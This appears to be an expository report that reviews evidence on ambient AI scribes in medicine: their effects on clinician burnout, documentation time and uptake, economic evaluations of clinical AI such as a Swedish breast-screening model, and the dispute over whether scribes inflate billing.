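The researchers at Ruijin Hospital could have done most of this. They already had a randomised comparison and answers from 95% of the patients, and could have asked the same patients six months later how far they could walk and how much pain they were in.

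## What clinicians report and what the records show

Clinicians also answer surveys about AI tools, and researchers can check some of their answers against electronic record systems, which log how long each clinician spends on each note. Ambient scribes are the best case for this comparison because researchers have studied them with surveys, record logs and observers in the consulting room. The main survey outcome is burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment from work that researchers score with standard questionnaires.

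### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two commercial scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to usual care. It ran for two months from November 2024.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin that randomised 66 practitioners, mostly doctors, to start using the Abridge scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks. VITAL-MD used the same stepped-wedge design but randomised hospitals instead of individuals. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the confidence intervals.

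| Change compared with no scribe (95% interval) | UCLA: DAX Copilot | UCLA: Nabla | Wisconsin: Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | 9.5% less (1.8% to 17.2% less) | 22 minutes a day less (10 to 33 less) |
| Exhaustion score, on a scale four points wide | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

The Wisconsin score also covers disengagement from other people at work. A fall of 0.44 is about 60% of the usual spread between practitioners, a large effect for software that writes notes. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by only 0.14 points.

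The UCLA results are more informative, because DAX Copilot relieved physicians about as much as Nabla did without clearly saving them time. Its users reported slightly larger improvements than Nabla's users on all three survey scales. On a 400-point scale of task load, for example, they reported a fall of 39.9 points, compared with 31.7 for Nabla's users. If relief came mainly from shorter documentation, Nabla's users should have gained more. The evidence is not conclusive, because a rough interval for the difference in time saved between the two products runs from almost nothing to 15 percentage points. Physicians also knew which group they were in, and some in the control group may have been disappointed, which could have affected their survey answers.

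A result for one scribe may not apply to another. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteer clinicians at Duke University try two scribes in random order, and HIStalk reports that one did notably better on satisfaction and note time.

### Observers and large roll-outs

Record logs often measure how long a note is open on the screen, so they can count a doctor's phone call to a pharmacy as writing time, whereas an observer can tell the two apart. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) studied 12 Dutch general practitioners who had never used a scribe, for two days without one and two days with one. Across 535 observed consultations, documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation with the scribe (interval 31 to 56).

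Patients' ratings of the visit did not change. Consultations were 61 seconds shorter on average, but the interval runs from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer, so a useful saving remains possible. For a GP who sees 25 patients a day, 42.7 seconds per patient adds up to about 18 minutes, close to the Wisconsin result.

The Singapore study *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* observed nine clinicians who already used a scribe regularly. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but total time per patient barely changed (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it). Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it. The clinicians chose which clinic sessions the observers attended, and being observed may have affected their behavior.

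These savings are far smaller than those in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated primary care visits but did not significantly shorten the visits.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of users with non-users. It used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, those with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (interval 13.7 to 18.3), a fall of about 10%. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they probably spent some of the saved time on other work there, such as answering patients' messages.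 Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly (3.1 minutes less, interval 6.8 less to 0.5 more).

A study of a Spanish hospital network covered far more visits but had a weaker comparison, because clinicians chose when to use the scribe. In *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues (2026) report that 2.3 million visits with a scribe averaged 15.01 minutes, compared with 14.65 minutes for visits without one. Clinicians could have used the scribe more often in visits that would have been longer or more complicated anyway, which would explain the extra 22 seconds.

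### Why impressions and logs disagree

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), by Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), directly compared physicians' reports with log data. It followed 310 physicians who chose to adopt a scribe. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% said that the scribe reduced their documentation time. As a group, their documentation time did fall in the logs, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour.

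Individual physicians' impressions were a poor guide to how much time they had saved. The study's model predicts that 31% of physicians whose logged time did not change would say the scribe "significantly" reduced it, compared with 43% of those who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly as much as the average physician spent on notes. The study found no significant association between perceived and actual savings, but the data don't rule out that a ten-minute saving nearly doubles the odds of a more favourable answer.

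One likely explanation is that the work became easier but not much shorter. Some of the Dutch GPs said that correcting a draft took less mental effort than typing a note. With a scribe, doctors also don't have to keep what the patient said in mind until they can write it down. A few GPs used to type while patients undressed for an examination and now just waited, so the scribe saved them typing without shortening the visit.

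Clinicians who take part in pilots are also often unusually keen. Sutter Health, a Californian health system, selected 100 clinicians for its pilot, and *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* reports that they included clinical leaders and champions of medical software. Only 57 of them completed both the before and after surveys, according to *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a systematic review.

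Surveys can also miss clinicians who stopped using the tool. In the Spanish network's surveys, the scribe's average rating rose from 4.89 out of 10 in May 2025 to 5.66 in July. But the May survey went to clinicians with more than 20 scribe visits, and the July survey to those with more than 50. Anyone who disliked the scribe and stopped after 30 visits could answer in May but not in July, so the average could have risen even if nobody's opinion changed. The response rates were 14.7% in May and 7.8% in July.

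Novelty and hope may also improve clinicians' answers. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout among 263 clinicians in six American health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and a new tool can still be exciting after a month. In the Wisconsin trial, the benefit showed no clear sign of fading, but nobody used the scribe for more than about 18 weeks.

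The logs can also miss corrections, depending on where the data are collected. Only two of the 12 Dutch GPs had a scribe connected to their record system. The others copied and pasted its summaries, so a record log would miss any corrections they made before pasting. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) uses editing data from inside the scribe, which would miss any corrections made afterwards in the record. The paper's author affiliations include Tandem Health, which sells medical scribes.

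Adjusting the logs for working hours can also create errors. For example, if a doctor has one hour of scheduled clinic and spends an hour on notes that evening, scaling to a standard eight-hour day turns that hour into eight hours of after-hours work. In the Wisconsin trial, the scribe seemed to save 30 minutes of after-hours work a day, but Afshar and Baumann found that scaling had produced extreme values. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the saving fell to 11 minutes and was no longer significant. Yet ten practitioners they interviewed described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe.

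The result also depends on what the scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes an emergency department that compared an AI scribe with human scribes. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with the AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

### Who uses the scribe, and how often

Clinicians who are given a scribe may not use it for every patient. Published rates of use differ greatly, partly because researchers count different groups of visits.

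| Setting | Share using the scribe | Visits or notes counted |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | 29.5% (Nabla), 33.5% (DAX Copilot) | All visits to physicians assigned that scribe |
| Wisconsin trial | 71% (median) | Notes by practitioners who had the scribe and had volunteered |
| UCSF | 58.7% | Visits to physicians who had opted in |
| Spanish network, December 2025 | 30.6% | All outpatient visits |
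| An American emergency department | 11.2% | All eligible visits |

Nabla's time saving at UCLA averaged 9.5% across all visits, but physicians used it on only a minority of them. If it saved time only on those visits, the saving there would be about 32% (rough interval 6% to 58%). The scribe may therefore work well when physicians use it, though they may also have chosen the visits that suited it best.

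A small share of clinicians often accounts for most of the use. In the emergency department, the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. Doctors there also tended to use it for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter, so the 28% saving in documentation time is based partly on comparing easier visits with harder ones. In Spain, the 7,147 clinicians who tried the scribe used it for an average of 327 visits each, but about half used it for 100 or fewer.

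Rotenstein and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of group changes the apparent benefit. The last row below is calculated from their figures, assuming that clinicians without a scribe saved nothing.

| Group in the five health systems | Clinicians | Minutes of documentation saved per eight scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 577 | 27.3 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 1,232 | 9.8 |
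| Everyone given a scribe | 1,809 | 16.0 |
| All clinicians in the study | 8,581 | 3.4 |

The 16.0 minutes is the useful figure for a hospital deciding how many licences to buy, because it will also pay for clinicians who hardly use the scribe. A manager who wants to know how much working time the whole outpatient service has gained needs the 3.4 minutes. The 27.3 minutes is probably the figure that publicity would use, but it may overstate what a reluctant doctor would gain from using the scribe more, because clinicians were not assigned to use it heavily.

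Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that most of the time saved went to physicians who were slow at documentation before they had a scribe, and suggest targeting the scribe at them. This makes sense if the aim is to save time, but it could deny the scribe to efficient physicians who would find it a relief.

Uptake can also grow quickly. About 19% of UCSF's eligible physicians had started using scribes by February 2025, and 70% were using them in 2026 (Medical Economics, 2026). Later adopters may be less enthusiastic than the physicians in the first studies, so the average benefit per user could fall as more join.

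### What saved time is worth

Small savings per visit can be multiplied into large weekly totals. In UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*, one of the researchers reasons that a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and saves two or three minutes on each could recover several hours a week. At the 42.7 seconds per visit that the Dutch study found, the same clinician would save about 70 minutes over a five-day week. The saved time is valuable only if someone uses it well or benefits from the rest. It could lead to more visits, better care or lower staff turnover, but each of these needs its own evidence.

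In the five health systems, clinicians with a scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week (interval 0.17 to 0.81). A hypothetical clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save 48 minutes on documentation, enough for two 20-minute visits. So most of the saved time did not become extra appointments, which is unsurprising because none of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe. A UCSF study found a slightly larger rise of 0.80 visits a week, along with billing changes that matter mainly for cost.

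Better care is harder to show. One Dutch GP reported using the extra time to deal with more complaints in each consultation, but the average number of complaints per consultation across all the GPs stayed at about 1.25. With the scribe, the treatment plan section of their notes was 57% longer, but the notes recorded 20% fewer symptoms. Physicians in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The extra eye contact in Singapore is a plausible improvement in care, but none of these studies measured whether patients' health improved.

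The effect of scribes on staff turnover is still unknown. Nearly all of the ten practitioners interviewed in Wisconsin said that they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away, but such statements are weak evidence of what people will do. If 7% of clinicians left each year without a scribe and 5% left with one, a trial would need about 2,200 clinicians in each group, followed for a year, to detect the difference, according to the standard sample-size formula. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials had 304 clinicians in total.

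### Whether lower burnout is enough

Lower burnout among staff can count as a benefit in its own right, and the Wisconsin researchers treated it as one by making practitioners' wellbeing their trial's main outcome. Disagreement between surveys and logs matters less for burnout than for time, because logs can be used to check whether a scribe saved a doctor an hour but not whether the doctor feels less exhausted. The evidence on burnout is also fairly strong by the standards of clinical AI, because the results of both randomised trials point in the same direction.

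In the opposing view, value is patients' health relative to cost, so lower burnout matters only if it improves health or lowers cost. Supporters of scribes often argue that it does. Van Linschoten and colleagues cite research linking high workload to worse care, lower patient safety and higher costs. But such links can mislead, because a short-staffed clinic may both exhaust its doctors and treat its patients badly, and relieving the doctors of typing would not fix the shortage. In the studies that timed scribes directly, doctors' work became lighter, but the Dutch patients rated their visits no better.

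Hospitals should count lower burnout as a benefit to staff and require separate evidence before claiming any benefit to patients. They should also avoid counting the same saved time as both better wellbeing and extra appointments. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that asking clinicians to see more patients could cancel out the gains in wellbeing. A hospital that justifies a scribe by its effect on burnout and then fills the saved minutes with appointments needs to measure burnout again.

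## Cost: projected savings and actual bills

To find out whether clinical AI saves money, economists can build a model that projects costs and health for years ahead, or they can examine what hospitals bill and spend once a system is in use. Most of the evidence on image readers and risk predictors comes from such models, which usually project savings. The best billing data cover ambient scribes and show that doctors bill slightly more after adopting one.

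### The cost of a healthy year

Models usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one, which researchers take from questionnaires such as the EQ-5D. Five years at a quality of 0.8 therefore count as four QALYs. Health systems can use QALYs to compare software that finds cancers with a drug that relieves pain.

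The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the cost of each extra QALY:

ratio = (cost with AI − cost without AI) ÷ (QALYs with AI − QALYs without AI)

In an invented example, AI screening costs €5 more per person than ordinary screening and adds 0.0005 QALYs per person, or about four hours of full health. The extra cost is therefore €10,000 per QALY gained. A health system willing to pay up to €25,000 per QALY would value the gain at €12.50 per person, leaving a net monetary benefit of €7.50 after the extra €5 is subtracted.

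| Assumptions | Extra cost per person | Extra QALYs per person | Cost per QALY | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | €5 | 0.0005 | €10,000 | €7.50 |
| Half the health benefit | €5 | 0.00025 | €20,000 | €1.25 |
| Half the benefit, plus €3 for upkeep | €8 | 0.00025 | €32,000 | −€1.75 |

Two modest changes turn the software from good value into poor value. No realistic trial could measure a difference of 0.0005 QALYs directly, so economists calculate it from a chain of assumptions about how many more cancers the software finds, how much earlier it finds them, and how much longer the patients then live.

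Economists say that software dominates the alternative if it saves money and improves health. Its cost-effectiveness ratio is negative, but so is the ratio for software that costs more and worsens health, so readers need to see the costs and the QALYs separately.

### What the models find and what they leave out

*The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 economic studies of AI that tailors care to individual patients, mostly by reading images or predicting risk. AI saved money in 26 of the 46 main results it compared (56%). In another 15 (33%), AI cost more, but each extra QALY cost less than the study's threshold. Effects were typically small, with a median gain of 0.006 QALYs (about two days of full health) and a median saving of $26 per person.

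A more recent review, *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026), is less favourable. It found that 36% of 98 evaluations clearly favoured AI, as did 44% of the 51 high-quality ones. The two reviews probably differ partly because they treat AI that improves health at a higher cost differently. Zhang and colleagues count it as good value if the extra cost per unit of health gained is below a threshold, while Van Kessel ranks results by dominance, which leaves such cases unclear. Van Kessel also concludes that the evidence does not support claims that AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year.

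Many of the studies left out important costs. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues) reviewed 117 evaluations, most of which reported savings or good value. Only 28% included the cost of putting the system into service, and 57% included the cost of running it. Most of the evaluations (63%) assessed tools at an early stage of development, before anyone could know these costs from experience. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) found that only four of 19 studies counted indirect costs. A median saving of $26 per person is small enough that omitted costs could cancel it.

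The models also tend to assume that clinicians do what the software recommends. Zhang and colleagues found that 40 of 50 analyses included the AI's accuracy, but only six accounted for whether clinicians acted on its output. In the invented screening example, if doctors followed up only 60% of the software's extra findings, the benefit would fall to 0.0003 QALYs and the cost per QALY would rise from €10,000 to about €16,700. In the Berlin trial of kidney transplant predictions, most doctors rarely opened the tool, so a model that assumed full use would have been badly wrong.

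AI's net monetary benefit was $665 per person lower (interval $174 to $1,157) when researchers compared it with the best available alternative, such as telemedicine, instead of usual care. The lower estimate is more relevant to a hospital that could buy either AI or the alternative.

Public bodies funded 16 of the 50 analyses, companies nine and non-profit organisations three. Six had mixed funding, eight had none and eight did not state their funding. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that company-funded studies reported a net benefit $248 higher than publicly funded ones. But the interval runs from $972 lower to $1,469 higher, so the difference is not evidence of bias in either direction. Their calculation also adjusts for the choice of comparison and perspective. If company funding encourages researchers to choose a weak comparison, this adjustment would remove some of the effect they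 were looking for.

### A Swedish model of breast screening

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. It uses early results from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which AI-supported reading found more cancers than two radiologists did. The model follows practice at Linköping University Hospital, where two radiologists read the 30% of examinations that the software scores highest and one radiologist reads the rest.

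The software saves almost nothing on reading after the licence fee. A radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 examinations in that time, so each reading costs about €2.72. Dropping the second reading for 70% of examinations saves €1.91 per examination, but the licence costs €1.90. Over the whole programme, screening 1,000 women costs €552 more with AI than without it.

The model still projects a total saving of €59,320, because it predicts that treating the women's cancers will cost €59,872 less. Finding a cancer early can prevent it from spreading, and treating a cancer that has spread costs about €22,750 a year. The women would also gain a total of 10.8 QALYs, about four days of full health each.

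These gains depend on Lyth and colleagues' assumption that every extra cancer the software finds would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer. Their model therefore has about one fewer interval cancer per 1,000 women in each round, which roughly halves the rate. MASAI's full results, published later, showed about 0.2 fewer per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

If the treatment savings shrank in proportion, about €12,000 per 1,000 women would remain, or €12 per woman over a lifetime of screening. That leaves out overdiagnosis. In the model, treating an early cancer costs about €12,700 in the first year alone, so treating one or two women per 1,000 for a harmless cancer would cancel the saving. But some of the extra cancers found in MASAI might otherwise have appeared as advanced disease after the trial's two years of follow-up, and finding them early would add to the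 benefit.

Lyth and colleagues also ran the model 1,000 times with different inputs, and AI both saved money and improved health in 95.2% of the runs. All the runs kept the assumption about interval cancers, so this figure is not the probability that AI saves money in a real clinic.

Savings and health gains also depend on how a clinic uses the software. Under MASAI's rule, which reserves double reading for examinations with the top score, screening 1,000 women would cost €5,394 less than ordinary double reading. Letting AI read the lowest-scoring examinations alone would save €29,376 on screening, but the health gain would fall from 10.8 QALYs to 5.2.

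Other models of breast screening have produced different results. In a British model described by Lyth and colleagues, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI lowered costs but slightly reduced health, because the researchers assumed that the AI would find fewer cancers. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI that read mammograms alone gained the most QALYs, but it produced 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, or 18,743 per QALY. Using AI to assist radiologists was better value. The cost of follow-up tests for healthy women is among the easiest to underestimate in a model.

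Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, said in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that cost-effectiveness still needed study. The next screening rounds will help, because they will show how many of the extra cancers found with AI would have been found later anyway.

### Doctors' billing with a scribe

American doctors bill in relative value units, which measure the work and expense of each service. Medicare pays a fixed sum per unit, about $32 in 2025. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare 698 physicians at UCSF who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not.

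Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week (interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's rate (interval about $1,450 to $4,630). The two groups' billing had moved in parallel before adoption, which supports the comparison. However, physicians chose whether to adopt, and those who planned to take on more patients may have been more eager to adopt.

UCSF reports that adopters' billing units rose by 5.8% and their visits by 2.8%, so roughly half of the extra revenue came from seeing more patients. The other half came from billing more per visit, by an average of 0.04 units or about $1.30. The extra visits provided more care, whatever their quality, but hospitals and insurers are arguing about the higher billing per visit.

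Rotenstein and colleagues estimated a smaller gain across five health systems. The two studies are not independent, since 552 of the 1,809 clinicians with scribes in the five-system study came from UCSF.

| Per clinician with a scribe | UCSF | Five health systems |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits a week | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Extra revenue a year at Medicare rates | $3,044 | $2,008 |
| 95% interval for extra revenue | $1,450 to $4,630 | $1,040 to $2,980 |

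In the five systems, the extra revenue was about $79 per extra visit. If an ordinary visit brings in around $100, the extra visits could account for all of that revenue without any rise in billing per visit. The analysis was exploratory and covered only visit fees, so it can't rule out a small rise.

Both estimates are lower than the price of a scribe, which is $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year, according to Hannah Neprash, an economist at the University of Minnesota, in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. A hospital's actual revenue could be higher because private insurers often pay more than Medicare, and tests and procedures ordered at the additional visits would add to it. But one scribe company advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, more than four times the UCSF estimate.

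Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in the share of claims that insurers refused. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI's notes met insurers' standards, but it is weak evidence that the bills were accurate. An insurer can pay a claim without reading the note, or pay for a cheaper visit than the one billed without refusing the claim. According to Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026), many insurers now pay for unusually expensive visits at one level lower, an average difference of about $50. At that rate, 61 downgraded visits a year, just over one a week, would cancel out the $3,044.

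### Whose money it is

An economic study's result can reverse depending on whose perspective it takes. The accounts below cover one physician for one year, using UCSF's estimate and a licence at $400 a month.

| Perspective | What it counts | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $3,044 of revenue minus $4,800 for the licence | $1,756 loss |
| Insurers and patients | $3,044 in higher payments | $3,044 loss |
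| Society | $4,800 for the licence, since the payments cancel out | $4,800 loss |

In return, the physician spends less time on notes and sees about 42 more patients a year. If those visits help people who would otherwise have waited months for an appointment, the scribe could be good value for society even though the hospital loses money on it. The hospital could also make a profit by billing more for the same care, with no gain to society. The table leaves out the cost of delivering the extra visits and the value of the physician's time, which a full study from society's perspective would include.

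Insurers set premiums according to what they expect to pay, so employers and households eventually bear most of the higher payments. Patients can also pay directly. Neprash gives the example of a scribe whose notes lead to a routine preventive visit being billed as a visit about a medical problem, which the patient discovers when the bill arrives.

In a publicly funded system such as Sweden's, much of the money stays within one budget, so there is less to gain from shifting costs. At Penda Health in Kenya, by contrast, any savings on antibiotics go to patients and insurers.

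Zhang and colleagues found that 38 of 50 published analyses counted only the health system's costs, while nine took society's perspective and one took the patient's. For breast screening, the health-system perspective leaves out the time women spend on follow-up tests and any wages they lose.

Hospital managers are under pressure to get a financial return from AI scribes. Advisory Board quotes Mac Boyter of the research firm KLAS, who says finance chiefs tell him that their clinicians love the tools but that they themselves "need to see the money". One chief medical information officer who had called scribes "magic" was now pushing for them to increase billing. Advisory Board sells research to hospitals, and its owner, Optum, has the same parent company as a large insurer.

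### Estimates from each side

Both sides have published larger estimates of how AI has changed billing, and neither estimate isolates the effect of AI.

Trilliant Health, a data company whose customers are mainly hospitals, studied six large health systems that had announced they were adopting ambient scribes. American clinics bill most visits at one of five levels. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that between 2018 and 2024 the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients.

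The study had no comparison group, and most of the period came before scribes were common. New national rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a billing level, with less weight on the recorded history and examination and more on the difficulty of the decision or the length of the visit. An earlier Trilliant analysis gives a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. Across physician offices, the share of established patients' visits billed at the second-highest level alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise is close to the lower end of the increases the six scribe users recorded.

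Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely because the software follows rules, and because fraud on this scale would need a conspiracy between companies or doctors. This argument is weak because a language model that drafts notes does not follow billing rules the way a calculator follows arithmetic, and several companies could independently design products to find the highest defensible code without conspiring. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, was more cautious in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, acknowledging that there is no hard evidence either way.

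The insurers' estimate comes from Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics company linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, which cover about one in three Americans. The estimate totals $2.3 billion. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* attributes $663 million of this to inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient care. The association writes that these sums "may be tied" to AI coding tools and "may be linked" to more aggressive coding. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), a news report from an association of health care finance staff, instead presents the estimate as a finding that AI "drove" the spending.

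*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by Blue Health Intelligence of inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Insurers usually pay American hospitals a set sum per admission, and more if the hospital records complications or other illnesses. The researchers calculated what admissions in 2024 and 2025 would have cost if the share with these diagnoses had stayed at its earlier level, and treated the difference from the actual cost as the cost of more intensive coding. They estimate that more intensive coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

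This method measures a change in coding, whatever caused it. The claims do not record whether a hospital used AI, so Wennberg and colleagues cite the timing, surveys of AI use and companies' press releases as evidence of AI's role. They also emphasise that complex admissions rose by 13.1 percentage points in a tenth of the hospitals and by only 4.2 points in the rest. But they chose that tenth because its coding had risen the most, so a large gap was certain. Comparing hospitals that had adopted AI coding with similar hospitals that had not would be much more informative. The brief describes only the inpatient analysis, although more than two thirds of the $2.3 billion is for outpatient care.

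Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the index is calculated from the same recorded diagnoses that insurers say are inflated, and it would also rise if hospitals recorded more complications for identical patients. The association also points out that insurers have exaggerated how ill their members are, which contributed to excess payments to private Medicare plans that one official estimate put at $40 billion. That is a reason to distrust both sides, but it is not evidence about scribes.

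### Fuller records or higher bills

A scribe could raise bills by recording work that doctors do but don't write down. According to Advisory Board, Bobby DuPre, who oversees medical software for a group of clinics, says exhausted doctors often document only enough for a middle-level visit, even when they have done more. A full note then supports the higher fee they had earned. A scribe could also raise bills by adding diagnoses that make no difference to the patient's care, or by suggesting a billing code that the visit doesn't justify.

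The best evidence on which of these is happening concerns anaemia after childbirth. In hospitals whose recorded rate of this diagnosis rose by more than 30%, the rate went from 4.0% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rate barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.2%. The first half of the rise could easily have been a correction, since it only brought the rate up to that of the other hospitals. The second half, which took it well above that level, is harder to explain as a correction.

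Shawn Stack of HFMA objects that doctors treat many cases of anaemia with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong. He is right, and this weakens the comparison with transfusions. But one insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. Stack's objection does not explain that result. The audit is fairly strong evidence of overcoding there, although the insurer chose an extreme example and used its own obstetrician, and the audit does not show that AI assigned the codes.

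Hospital records could answer the question more directly than claims do. An independent reviewer could check each woman's blood test results for anaemia. Reviewers could also listen to a random sample of clinic visit recordings and choose a billing level for each, without knowing what the doctor billed or whether a scribe drafted the note. Visits without a scribe would need recordings too, so the software would have to run for some doctors without showing them its draft.

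Suppose reviewers listen to 1,000 visits of each kind and decide that 550 in each group should be billed at $130 instead of $100.

| | Visits billed at the higher fee | Total billed |
|---|---|---|
| Without a scribe | 450 | $113,500 |
| With a scribe | 600 | $118,000 |
| What the reviewers think is right | 550 | $116,500 |

The scribe raises the bill by $4,500, of which $3,000 corrects earlier underbilling and $1,500 is overbilling. A study of claims alone would show only the total, so one side could call the whole increase corrected underbilling and the other could call it overbilling.

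Even the accurate $3,000 doesn't improve patients' health, because they had the same visits. Oakes makes this point about billing a visit at $130 instead of $100. Doctors may deserve the money, and underpaying them could eventually reduce the supply of care. But for an insurer or a patient, an honest correction is still a higher price for the same treatment. If such corrections happened everywhere, insurers and the government could respond by lowering the fee for each billing level.

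Neprash and her colleague Paige Nong are leading a national study of Medicare claims that should improve on the estimates so far. McDill (2026), writing for the University of Minnesota, reports that it will compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, and separate spending on extra visits from spending on more intensive billing. The researchers planned to finish in December 2026. Claims data will not show whether a higher billing code was justified, so the study can measure how much more Medicare pays but probably not how much of the increase was warranted.

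### What a hospital should count

The licence is often a minor part of what a system costs. For example, a hypothetical hospital with 20,000 admissions a year buys an early-warning system that raises alerts for 18% of patients, as the first Epic sepsis model did in Michigan. Connecting it to the hospital's records costs $200,000, Stanford's estimate for a single model, or $40,000 a year over five years.

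| Cost | Calculation | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Supplier's price | 80,000 |
| Connection to the record system | $200,000 over five years | 40,000 |
| Monitoring the software's accuracy | Half of an analyst's time | 60,000 |
| Training | 400 staff for one hour at $50 | 20,000 |
| Answering alerts | 3,600 alerts, 15 minutes each, at $60 an hour | 54,000 |
| Total | | 254,000 |

The licence accounts for less than a third of the total. The table leaves out treatment and tests that follow from the alerts, and it assumes that the hospital needs no new staff. Kaiser Permanente's programme needed remote nurses and rapid-response nurses around the clock, and that staffing would cost far more than any item in the table.

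The total is $12.70 per admission. If the system saved 1.44 lives per 1,000 admissions, as in the invented hospital whose staff responded to 60% of alerts, it would prevent about 29 deaths a year at roughly $8,800 each. Few treatments are such good value, and the system would still be good value at twice the cost. The main economic uncertainty for an early-warning system is therefore whether it saves lives at all. Costs matter much more for screening software and scribes, where the benefit per person is small and a few dollars can change whether the tool is good value.

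A hospital should include in the cost of an AI scribe the time clinicians spend correcting drafts, checks on the accuracy of billing codes, and appeals when insurers pay less than the doctor billed. Appeals take staff time at both the hospital and the insurer and don't improve anyone's health. Daniel Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by Advisory Board, expects the hospitals with the most sophisticated tools to win these disputes, rather than a family doctor practising alone in a poor neighbourhood.

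Time savings are the easiest to overstate. Lyth and colleagues value each hour of radiologists' reading time saved at €79. But if a hospital keeps the same radiologists on the same salaries, its wage bill does not change, and it pays €1.90 more per examination for the licence. The freed hours may be very useful, for example in shortening the wait for other scans, but they reduce spending only if the hospital employs fewer radiologists, cuts overtime or outsourced reading, or avoids a hire it would otherwise have needed. Avoiding a hire is plausible in Sweden, where radiologists are scarce.

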